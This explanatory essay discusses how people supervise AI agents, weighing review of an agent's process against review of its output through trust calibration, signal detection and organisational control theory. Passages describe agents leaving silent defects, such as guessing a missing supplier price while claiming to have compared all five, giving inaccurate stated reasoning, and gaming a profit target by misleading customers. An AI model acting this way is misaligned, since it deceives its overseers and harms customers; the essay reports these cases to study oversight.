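# Supervising AI agents in professional work: when to review the process and when to review the output

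## Output, process and calibrated trust: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with tools. It may search the web, edit files, run code or fill in forms. People now give agents work they used to do themselves, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Output review means checking the finished work without examining how the agent produced it. Process review means checking the plan, steps, sources or reasoning behind the work. The choice between them predates AI, and organisation theorists have long asked when a manager should watch the work and when to measure the result. Engineers have asked how closely a pilot or plant operator should watch a machine that usually works correctly.

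### From doing the work to reviewing it

People who write their own report know its weak spots, such as a figure they copied in a hurry or a source they only skimmed. Someone who receives the same report from an AI agent has to find them by reading, testing or asking.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied this change by watching 19 experienced software developers work with AI coding agents and then asking them to draw their own workflows. The researchers started from supervisory control, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages (plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn), and judging the result is part of monitoring. The developers, however, described reviewing the completed work as a separate stage. They also added a stage called waiting, in which they left the AI agent running and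 planned the next job or watched YouTube. These two additions are probably connected, since a supervisor who has not watched the work starts the review knowing little about how it was done.

A developer's written plan now also serves as the AI agent's instructions. No plan states everything its author wants, so the AI agent guesses at the rest. One participant described looking in review for "the gap between my intent and the result". A reviewer therefore has to catch both poor work and competent work that differs slightly from what the developer wanted.

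None of this is peculiar to programmers. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which examines the use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own staff use it for recruiting, sales, planning and data analysis too, and work increasingly takes the form of tasks that they delegate and then supervise. (OpenAI is hardly a typical employer, so the mix elsewhere may look different.)

*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that delegation frees a person for higher-level work but also disengages them from the output. The work of checking remains, though *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that it moves to other stages. Before the task, someone has to decide what the AI agent may do and which actions need a person's confirmation. While the agent runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for a person to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and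 repair any side effects, and if a client disputes the work, the organisation needs the evidence again.

### What a reviewer can look at, and when

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI agent to compare five suppliers and recommend one. She has four things she could examine:

- the plan, which lists the suppliers and the criteria that the AI agent intends to use;
- the action log, which records what it did: pages opened, filters set, calculations run;
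- the stated reasoning, which is the text it generated about why it did those things;
- the finished work, here a two-page recommendation.

The action log and the stated reasoning together make up the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for everything a system displays about its progress, including planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries, citations and browser screenshots. It is useful to distinguish the log from the reasoning because they are different kinds of evidence. When an AI agent compares suppliers, the log records each price list it opened, while its claim to have compared all five suppliers is more text from the same model that wrote the recommendation.

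Now suppose the log shows only four price lists. The memo still has five rows in its table and reads fluently, but the fifth price is a guess. This is a silent defect, an error that leaves the work looking complete and passes the visible checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes two ways in which delegation makes such errors easier to miss. The first is compression, where a short result replaces many steps and hides the decisive one. The second is substitution, where the system that did the work also supplies the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence. Source links are of limited help. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on verifying the work of web-browsing AI agents, points out that a reviewer who follows a link may land on the page without the sorting and filters the agent had applied, and must then rebuild the search by hand.

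Reviewing the process is also useful even when the recommendation is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that an AI agent can reach the right output for the wrong reasons. For example, if an agent correctly identifies the cheapest supplier using last year's prices, the manager can't conclude that its recommendation will be right next quarter.

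When to review is a separate question from what to review. Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 developers and found them overseeing AI agents in at least four ways. Before a task, they configured the system (the paper calls this "a priori control") and worked out a plan jointly with it. They monitored it in real time during the task and reviewed the result afterwards. Some systems also issue approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow one action before the AI agent takes it. So process review can happen at any point, while output review has to wait until the work is finished. The manager could read the plan on Monday before anything runs, or open the log on Friday after she has received the memo.

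Timing matters because a supervisor may notice a problem too late to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring, the ability to notice a problem, from intervention, the ability to do something about it. If an AI agent places an order with the wrong supplier, reading the log at the end of the week may show why, but the order will already have gone out.

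### Calibrated trust

How much a supervisor reviews depends partly on trust. The standard vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on cockpits, process plants, ship navigation and relationships between people. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone who is vulnerable reach their goals in an uncertain situation.

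Lee and See want designers to aim for appropriate trust, which sometimes means less trust. They open with examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

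Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, leads to what Lee and See call misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. Later writers mostly call the resulting behaviour overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work.

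A supervisor's trust can be right on average and still be useless for deciding what to check. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an AI agent gets 95% of one kind of task right and 60% of another, and its supervisor trusts it about equally on both, resolution is poor. They use "functional specificity" to mean the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system, such as formatting references rather than finding them. "Temporal specificity" is the degree to which trust follows changes over time, such as a software update. Because AI agents do many kinds of work under one product name, calibrated trust in them is best understood as trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

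Lee and See also divide the information on which people base their trust into three kinds. Performance information describes what the automation does, including its track record; process information describes how it operates; and purpose information describes why its designers built it. Output review yields performance information, and process review yields process information. Lee and See recommend showing operators both past performance and intermediate results in a form they can follow, but warn that information alone will not produce appropriate trust. These categories apply only partly to AI agents. In 2004, "process" meant the algorithms of an autopilot or a pump controller, which an engineer could in principle lay out in full, whereas an AI agent's trace is looser evidence of how the agent operates.

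Trust also affects how much evidence a supervisor collects. People may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. They tend not to use automation they distrust, so they have little chance to find out if it has improved.

### Why stated trust and reliance need separate measures

In Lee and See's scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the time available all affect whether trust leads to reliance. On their account, asking people how much they trust an AI agent therefore cannot establish whether they rely on it appropriately. For example, a manager with ten minutes to a deadline may accept a report that she doubts.

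The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported little trust in AI systems but relied on them anyway, because the systems were always available and nobody was there to judge a mistake. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) notes that people may also claim to trust an AI system but behave as though they do not.

Self-reported checking also seems only loosely tied to trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, nearly all of them frequent chatbot users, and found no detectable correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting on them (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to +.17). This result only makes a moderate or strong linear relationship unlikely in this group. Most respondents were students, and the survey measured each attitude or habit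 with a single item. Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question moved the correlation to −.12, still compatible with zero. The survey also relied on people's own reports of how often they check and did not test how well they do it.

The remedy is to ask users about their trust, record their decisions, and report both results side by side. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by collecting a trust rating after each problem and then counting how often, on the next problem, users who initially disagreed with the AI system switch to its answer.

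### Measuring reliance: a worked example

Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. The two authors point out that this figure alone does not show whether reliance was appropriate. For example, suppose a reviewer sees 100 pieces of work from an AI agent, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accepts 88 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The reviewer's decision accuracy is 92%, even though they accepted most of the wrong work.

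| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right work | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong work | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

She accepts 88 of the 90 correct pieces (98%), so she shows hardly any underreliance. Her detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She misses the other 6 errors and approves the work, so 6 of the 94 pieces she accepts (6.4%) are wrong.

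Her overall accuracy is 92%, from 88 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections. A person who approved everything unread would score 90%. Missed errors have little effect on overall accuracy because most of the work is right. A colleague who rejected all 10 wrong pieces and 8 of the right ones would also score 92%, with a detection rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, helps to describe the difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate reviewers whose accuracy is equal and whose errors are not. The theory splits performance into sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell wrong work from right, and the criterion (c), the amount of evidence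 a person wants before calling something wrong. If H is the detection rate and F the share of right work that the reviewer rejects, the textbook formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, H is 0.40 and F is 2/90, or 0.022, so d′ is about 1.76 and c about 1.13. The positive c means that she leans towards accepting.

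Suppose she keeps the same sensitivity but drops that leaning, so that c falls to zero. She would catch about 8 of the 10 errors, but she would also send back about 17 of the 90 correct pieces, and her accuracy would drop to roughly 81%. Her detection rate would double because she is more suspicious of the work, even though she is no better at judging it. Anyone who claims that a new way of reviewing finds more errors therefore also needs to report how much correct work the reviewers rejected.

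The 6.4% depends on the AI agent as well as on the reviewer. If 30 pieces in a batch of 100 are wrong and her habits stay the same, she will accept about 68 right pieces and 18 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the work she approves will be faulty.

In ordinary work, the supervisor doesn't have this table. She sees 94 acceptances and 6 rejections, and the silent defects among the 94 stay hidden until a customer or an auditor finds them. To fill in the row for wrong work, someone has to plant known errors, wait for outcomes or pay an independent expert to recheck the work.

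Process review is useful here only if it catches some of the six missed errors. The reviewer may have missed them through automation bias, the tendency to let an automated result replace one's own search for evidence, or the finished work may have held no sign of them. For example, the action log shows that the AI agent never opened the price list, but the memo does not. A clumsy paragraph, by contrast, is visible in the memo, and reading the log won't make it easier to spot. Reading the log also takes time on all 100 pieces, including the 90 that were fine. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead rational workers to sharply different habits, with some of them delegating too much and checking less. Whether to review the process therefore depends on whether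 it raises the detection rate enough on a given task to justify the extra time.

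## When managers watch the work and when they measure the result

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) explains how organisations control work, starting with a puzzle at a parts distributor. The company's purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped those items needed about 1,400 employees, including roughly 150 managers.

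Ouchi explained that buyers could ask several manufacturers for quotes and let competition set the price, so their manager could judge their decisions by cost without following each step. Nobody could put a market price on picking and packing an order, so foremen watched the packers and corrected them.

### Two conditions and four cells

According to Ouchi, the right kind of control depends on how well a manager understands the steps that lead to a good result and how well she can measure that result. In *Control*, Eisenhardt (1985) combines Ouchi's scheme with economics and calls the understanding of the steps "task programmability". A task is highly programmable if someone could write down in advance how to do it properly. Behaviour control means judging workers by whether they follow those steps, and outcome control means judging them by what they produce. These closely resemble process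 review and output review, although control also covers instructions and pay.

Purchasing alone can supply a task for each of the four combinations:

| | Manager understands the steps | Manager does not understand the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is easy to measure** | Behaviour or outcome control. Ouchi's example: the Apollo moon programme. In purchasing: ordering standard bolts | Outcome control. Ouchi's example: a women's boutique. In purchasing: negotiating a discount |
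| **Result is hard to measure** | Behaviour control. Ouchi's example: a tin-can plant. In purchasing: vetting a supplier for forged safety certificates | Shared values, or "clan" control. Ouchi's example: a corporate research laboratory. In purchasing: choosing a partner to develop a new component |

A buyer who needs standard bolts should collect quotes, compare them with the specification and order from the cheapest reliable supplier. Her manager can check that she took those steps or compare the price she paid with the market price. Negotiation is harder to script because good negotiators often can't explain what they do, so the manager looks at the discount. When the buyer vets a supplier for forged certificates, the manager knows the procedure but has to examine the check itself, because accidents are rare even when the check is careless.

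If a manager is choosing a partner to develop a component that doesn't exist yet, nobody can list the right steps, and it may take ten years to judge the result. Ouchi thinks organisations in this position rely on selecting people who already share their aims, and on long training and professional rituals to maintain those aims.

(The tin-can plant is a slightly odd example of work with a result that is hard to measure, since anyone can inspect a can. Ouchi's point is that a manager who knows every machine ran correctly doesn't need to.)

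The Apollo example shows why a manager who can both watch the work and measure the result shouldn't always rely on the result just because it's simpler to measure. Mission planners could specify every step, and they could judge the result unambiguously by whether the capsule came back. But even one failure would have been too serious to accept, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored the whole process.

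### Buying information or paying by results

Ouchi's scheme treats a manager's information as a fixed feature of the task, but in agency theory, which comes from economics, the manager can buy more of it. The theory studies how a "principal", who delegates work, should contract with an "agent", who does it (called "the worker" here). Eisenhardt sets out the argument in a few steps.

Suppose the worker would prefer to make less effort than the principal wants. If the principal can see what the worker does, she pays for the right behaviour. Otherwise, the worker may shirk and still collect the wage. The principal can pay for information about the worker's behaviour, through budgeting systems, cost accounts or extra layers of management. Or she can pay by results, which gives the worker a reason to make an effort even when nobody is watching.

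Results depend partly on luck, however. A buyer with a bonus for savings loses money when steel prices jump, however well she negotiated. Most people dislike carrying that risk, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept it. If B is the cost of observing behaviour, O the cost of measuring outcomes and R the extra pay for risk, behaviour control is the cheaper choice when

B < O + R.

For example, suppose that supervising the buyer costs $6,000 a year, measuring her savings costs $2,000, and she wants $3,000 more on average to accept variable pay. Paying by results then costs $5,000, which is cheaper than supervision. If steel prices become more volatile and she wants $6,000 more, the total rises to $8,000 and supervision is cheaper.

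Eisenhardt points out that a worker who wants exactly what the principal wants doesn't need to be measured in either way. She also notes that R disappears if the worker doesn't mind risk, leaving only the measurement costs to compare. Both cases were mostly theoretical in 1985.

### Sales pay in 54 shops

Eisenhardt tested the combined theory on the pay of sales staff. She contacted all 95 specialty shops in a suburban San Francisco Bay Area shopping centre and received usable answers from 54. She counted the 33 shops that paid a salary or hourly wage as using behaviour control. The other 21 paid at least 30% of earnings as commission, which she counted as outcome control. She judged programmability mainly by how much service a sale involved, since a cashier's work is easier to script than that of someone who helps customers choose a camera.

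Programmability was by far the best predictor of whether shops paid salary or commission (F = 27.8): those that offered more service were more likely to pay commission. Shops with closer supervision were more likely to pay salaries (F = 6.1), as were small chains, where a commission system cost more to run (F = 4.7). Uncertainty, which she measured by the number of competitors and the failure rates in each line of business, had the weakest effect (F = 3.6, significant only at the 10% level). Together the four variables explained 49% of the variance and classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% if every shop had been put in the larger group.

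This is good evidence that managers in one shopping centre chose roughly as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that they chose well. Eisenhardt expected competition in retailing to favour efficient pay schemes, but she did not compare the shops' performance under salaries and commissions. She also left shared values out of the test, because shops rarely select staff rigorously and don't keep them for long.

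Researchers also disagree about whether one kind of control can replace the other. In Eisenhardt's sample, small chains, which found commissions expensive to administer, supervised their staff more closely, and she took this as a sign that supervision was replacing commissions. Ouchi and Maryann Maguire had concluded the opposite in 1975, after studying employees across five levels of hierarchy. They found that the two controls were independent and had different causes. Managers measured output when they needed to show legitimate evidence of performance, and watched behaviour when they understood the work well enough to give instructions. Both findings may be right, because Eisenhardt studied pay schemes while Ouchi and Maguire studied how managers monitor people.

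The disagreement matters for supervising AI agents. If the controls are substitutes, a supervisor who checks the finished work well enough doesn't need to read the log. If they are independent, a supervisor may need results to show a client and the log to correct how the agent works. In some professions the client needs the process record too. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on accountability for AI systems, argues that an audit conclusion without supporting documentation has no value.

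### An AI agent in the worker's place

In agency theory, information about a worker's behaviour is expensive to gather. For an AI agent, gathering it costs almost nothing, since software can record every page the agent opens and every file it changes. Monitoring an agent also avoids a problem that Ouchi described among human employees. Obvious monitoring harms their sense of autonomy, so they comply without enthusiasm and then need even closer supervision.

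Most of the effort in monitoring an AI agent now goes into understanding the record of its work. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that monitoring requires designs that let the principal understand what the agent is doing as well as observe it. In the law article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that monitoring may not be effective for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A complete log of 400 actions can take longer to follow than doing the task by hand.

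A manager can also ask a human subordinate to explain the job back to her. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, observes that management theory developed around subordinates whose understanding a manager could check in conversation. An AI agent will also answer such questions, but the reasoning it states may not be accurate.

Paying by results fares worse. Kolt warns that incentives may not work on AI agents either. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a principal who wants to use them must either understand what "motivates" an AI agent or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. An AI agent has no income to lose and needs no extra pay for risk, so R is zero. That might seem to make outcome control a bargain. But a bonus affects a buyer before she starts negotiating, whereas measuring an AI agent's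 results changes nothing until someone rejects the work, rewrites the instructions or stops using the product. The employer also keeps all the risk that a commission would have shifted to the worker. (Developers do use rewards to train models, but a purchasing manager can't usually retrain the product she subscribes to.)

An AI agent has no wish to avoid effort, but its aims can still diverge from its user's. If they never did, Eisenhardt's argument would make control by measurement unnecessary. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replaces the assumption of rival interests with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning dispositions the AI agent has inherited or developed that depart from what its user set out to do. Other companies' interests can also influence the agent. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, the provider, the platform and the tools steer an AI agent along with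 its user, and each may introduce preferences that conflict with the user's. For instance, an AI agent that runs on an online marketplace might rank the marketplace's own suppliers first.

An AI agent can also satisfy a measure without doing the work the measure was supposed to represent. Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The result is easy to measure, but the bank balance doesn't show whether the agent misled customers or broke the platform's rules. People exploit measures too, and Ouchi warned that control systems built on unreliable measurements tend to reward a narrow range of maladaptive behaviour. But a salesperson usually has some idea which tricks would get her sacked and a reason to avoid them.

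For work that nobody can script or measure, Ouchi proposed relying on shared values, which is the hardest part of his scheme to apply to AI agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents as a "partial organizational analogue". They divide work into roles and hand it over to one another, but they lack the motivation, identity and socialisation of human staff. An AI agent reviews another's work because a prompt, a permission and a validation rule lead it to. A developer's training may instil something that works like shared values, but Ouchi's clans depend on stable membership and on members getting to know one another over time, and a provider can replace the model behind an AI agent in a single update.

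*Workerville* (2026) sets out a way to study empirically whether an AI agent's behaviour varies systematically with organisational conditions, while holding the model and the task fixed. The paper starts from principal-agent theory and focuses on counterproductive behaviour, which in human organisations means intentional conduct that harms the organisation or its members.

### Which predictions survive

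Once pay for risk drops out, the comparison needs another term, the loss from errors that a review misses. Write L<sub>B</sub> for the expected loss after process review and L<sub>O</sub> for the expected loss after output review. Let B now cover the time needed to understand the log. Process review is then worth choosing over output review when

B + L<sub>B</sub> < O + L<sub>O</sub>.

Ouchi's reasoning about Apollo also applies on a small scale. Suppose an AI agent writes 100 supplier reports. Checking the finished reports costs $3 each and misses six errors in total, while following the logs costs $10 each and misses two. If each missed error costs $100, output review costs $900 in total and process review costs $1,200. If each missed error costs $500, the totals are $3,300 and $2,000, so process review is cheaper.

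We can check Eisenhardt's four predictions and Ouchi's advice on shared values against these changes. The right-hand column contains inferences from the theory, not experimental findings.

| Prediction for human workers | For AI agents |
|---|---|
| The more programmable the task, the more managers should rely on behaviour control | Survives: a supervisor who knows the right steps can compare the log with them |
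| Better information about behaviour favours behaviour control | Survives only if the supervisor can understand the information; a complete log is not enough |
| Costly outcome measurement favours behaviour control | Survives |
| Uncertain outcomes favour behaviour control | Survives for a new reason: luck makes the result a poor guide to how well the AI agent worked |
| If managers can neither script nor measure the work, they should rely on shared values | Fails, or at least has no established substitute |

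The failure in the last row may affect a lot of work. An organisation that can write down every step of a job can often automate it with ordinary software, so people are likely to use AI agents for jobs they can't fully script. When the results of those jobs are also hard to measure, neither process review nor output review works well.

Eisenhardt writes that an organisation can still redesign a job so that behaviour is easy to observe, or invest in better information. The manager who needs a development partner could ask an AI agent for a list of firms with a certain patent, their accounts for three years and the names of past clients. She can verify each of these and then choose the partner herself.

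### Rebuilding the theory for AI

Some scholars would rather not adapt agency theory to AI at all. Vaezi (2026) argues in *Rethinking Agency Theory* that applying a theory of human and organisational relationships to AI leads to category errors and confusion about who is responsible. This objection is strongest where the theory relies on motives. It applies less to the observation that a person who delegates work often can't see how it was done, which is true whether or not the recipient has interests of its own.

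Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, keeps the problem of delegation but replaces the pay contract with a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an AI agent may do in one workflow. It covers the boundaries of the task, the agent's permissions, the evidence required before it acts, the conditions that send a case to a person, the level of autonomy and the events that trigger a new review. Holmström starts from a field experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4, now an old model, worked faster and better on some tasks but gave fewer correct answers on one outside the model's abilities. Success at one step is therefore weak evidence of success at the next, even when the two steps look alike.

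His running example is customer billing. At the advisory level, an AI agent drafts a reply about an invoice and a person sends it. At the next level, the agent may send a standard reply itself only if the ledger matches, the policy text is approved, and the case shows no sign of hardship or fraud. It may never waive a fee. At the highest level, it closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, subject to logging and limits.

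The contract in effect moves work between Ouchi's cells. The instruction "send this reply if these four records agree" is easy to script, unlike "handle billing," and a reviewer can check the log against its conditions. The billing case is an illustration, and Holmström reports no field test of whether such contracts reduce errors.

*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes delegated agency theory, which describes delegation from the user's side. Its central idea is delegation fidelity, or how well users think the behaviour they experience matches the terms they believe they set. Four design features should improve it: clear terms, an AI system suited to the task, visible governance and the capacity to recover from mistakes. The theory links these features to two classic agency problems, adverse selection (choosing an unsuitable worker because one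 can't see its quality beforehand) and moral hazard (hidden misconduct after work begins).

The proposal is conceptual, and its questionnaire, the user Delegation Quality Index, still needs validation. The index is also difficult to use for supervising work because it treats fidelity as a perception. An AI agent that leaves a hidden defect could score well until someone discovers the error.

Grote, Parker and Crowston mainly argue in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* that control and accountability should go together for the people around an AI system. They define control as understanding what the system is doing and being able to predict and influence it. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can pass judgement. A person who must answer for a system she can't control has the motive to prevent harm but lacks the means, while a person with control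 but no accountability may act purely in her own interest.

Who should answer for the outcome depends on how autonomous and adaptive the system is. If users can understand and correct it, they can answer for its results, provided developers have given them the means. If the system is too complex for users, developers become accountable, and they can freeze it once it reaches the desired accuracy. With the most opaque systems, developers can restrict the conditions of use, for example by limiting face recognition to well-lit photographs. If senior managers push developers beyond what they can control, those managers become accountable.

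Grote and colleagues present this as six propositions and leave the testing to future research. It also sits awkwardly with Holmström's position that human managers remain accountable for outcomes even when they did not carry out the steps themselves. The practical difference may be small if the organisation limits the AI agent's authority to work that the manager can actually review. It is large if she has to sign off 200 reports a day and has time to open ten, because she then answers for 190 reports that she had no chance to check. (How accountability changes people's judgement is a question for experiments.)

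An organisation can also restore control by choosing a simpler system. Grote and colleagues describe researchers who worked with a public health agency on an AI tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. They had planned a complex model but settled on a slightly less accurate one that everyone involved could understand.

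## How people perform when judged on process or on results

Ouchi and Eisenhardt explain which kind of control managers choose, but not whether people work better under one or the other. Psychologists have tested this in experiments that compare process accountability, where people expect to justify how they decided, with outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for how the decision turned out. The participants are all human, and many are students.

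### The early case for process accountability

For years, most laboratory evidence favoured process accountability. In a much-cited 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), reports that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgements. For example, the answers people called 70% likely were right closer to 70% of the time.

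Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability might raise stress beyond the point where it helps people think. Someone who expects questions about her method knows she will be safe if it is defensible. They also pointed out that outcome accountability gives no guidance on how to succeed, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Patil and colleagues list other experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and less inclined to keep putting money into failing projects. Van Rinsum's *How to improve project funding decisions* (2020) reports an eye-tracking study in a business setting, in which a process focus led to better decisions than an outcome focus.

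However, process-accountable participants in the 1996 study also used irrelevant information more often, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen note in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017). It is hard to say how large the benefit was. Sharon and colleagues left the study out of their meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), because it lacked the means and standard deviations they needed.

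### Adding up the evidence or remembering a similar case

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) challenged the early view in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* by varying the kind of task. They ran three studies of "multiple-cue judgment", in which people estimate something from several clues. In one comparison, 43 people held accountable for their outcomes and 44 held accountable for their process predicted the popularity of products called easyphones.

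The authors distinguish two kinds of task. In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer:

y = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose a courier charges $5 per delivery, plus $2 per kilogram and $1 for every 10 kilometres. A 3 kg parcel travelling 40 km costs $15, and an extra kilogram adds $2 however far the parcel goes.

In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another, as in

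y = a + b x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose a buyer is judging how likely a supplier is to halt the production line. Slow delivery is dangerous when stock is low, but it hardly matters if the warehouse holds six months of stock. Low stock also hardly matters if the supplier delivers overnight. If the buyer gives every slow supplier the same penalty, she will be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

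People can approach such tasks by "cue abstraction", in which they work out how much each cue matters and combine the weighted cues. They can also use "exemplar memory", in which they recall similar cases and take the answer from those. Hoffmann and colleagues use the example of marking essays. A teacher who gives coherent reasoning more weight than formal criteria is using cue abstraction, while a tutor who compares each essay with sample cases from the professor is using exemplar memory. The buyer may also use exemplar memory, spotting the dangerous supplier because it reminds her of one that caused a shortage two years ago.

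De Langhe and his co-authors found that process accountability consistently improved judgement on elemental tasks, compared with outcome accountability. The advantage disappeared on configural tasks. They argue that expecting to justify a method makes people apply rules more carefully but does not improve their recall from memory, and that adding up cues works only when each cue contributes independently. The effect also varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style. Participants who scored low on a scale of rational thinking applied the rule-based strategy more consistently when they were accountable for their process.

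(Patil and colleagues describe the 2011 result more strongly, writing that outcome accountability increased performance on configural tasks. Hoffmann and her co-authors report that accuracy there did not differ between the two conditions, which fits the original abstract better.)

Hoffmann's team suspected that process accountability might worsen judgement on configural tasks by pushing people to rely less on memory and more on rules. They asked 144 people in Berlin to estimate how poisonous bugs were from pictures showing their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The task was configural because the features combined by multiplication. Everyone practised on 250 trials with feedback. On 20 of these, chosen at random, one group had to explain their judgement well enough for another person to reproduce it. A second group stated how much each feature contributed, and a third did neither. All of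 them then judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

Having to explain their judgements had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. The results on the new bugs were about 5.6 times as likely if the three conditions had no effect on accuracy as if they had one, a ratio known as a Bayes factor. People who had to explain themselves didn't switch to rules either. A second experiment found no benefit on an elemental task, although the 2011 studies had found one there. Explaining a judgement did lower people's confidence in it.

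The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability. In Hoffmann's experiment, every participant saw the correct answers during practice and earned money for accuracy, so the researchers were testing the effect of adding justification to a reward for results. A company that already measures results and is considering asking for explanations too is closer to Hoffmann's set-up, and should expect less benefit from requiring them.

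### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, objected more broadly that the early evidence came mostly from single sessions on stable tasks where the experimenters knew the right answers. Outside the laboratory, people have to cope with luck and changing conditions, and they have time to learn.

The researchers therefore ran their comparison inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. All of them took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught them to look for comparable past events, update on news and review old mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process,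 outcome or hybrid accountability.

Forecasters in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from activity that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasoning without seeing the probability attached to it. The outcome group received Brier scores, which measure how far forecasts were from what happened:

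Brier score = Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)²,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to each possible answer and o<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the rest. Someone who puts 75% on the right one of two answers scores 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts (lower is better) | Share of views of a written explanation that led the reader to revise a forecast |
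|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was slightly more accurate than the process group (d = 0.23, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores). On a two-answer question, someone would score 0.277 by putting about 63% on the right answer and 0.330 by putting about 59% on it. Among individual forecasters, the difference was even smaller, about 0.018 Brier points, and it was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individual hybrid forecasters did about as well as the outcome group throughout.

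Chang and colleagues think outcome accountability left people free to experiment and learn what worked. That is plausible, but the groups also received different feedback. The outcome group saw accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned how the questions had turned out but did not see its own Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome group therefore had months of practice with the measure used to compare the groups, which may explain part of its lead. The researchers also say that they tried only one version of each regime, and that someone can always argue for a better set of guidelines.

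In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. One possible explanation is that good forecasters tend to use the guidelines, but using them may not make other people good forecasters, especially when they are scored on it. A manager who grades people on a checklist drawn from her best performers might run into the same problem.

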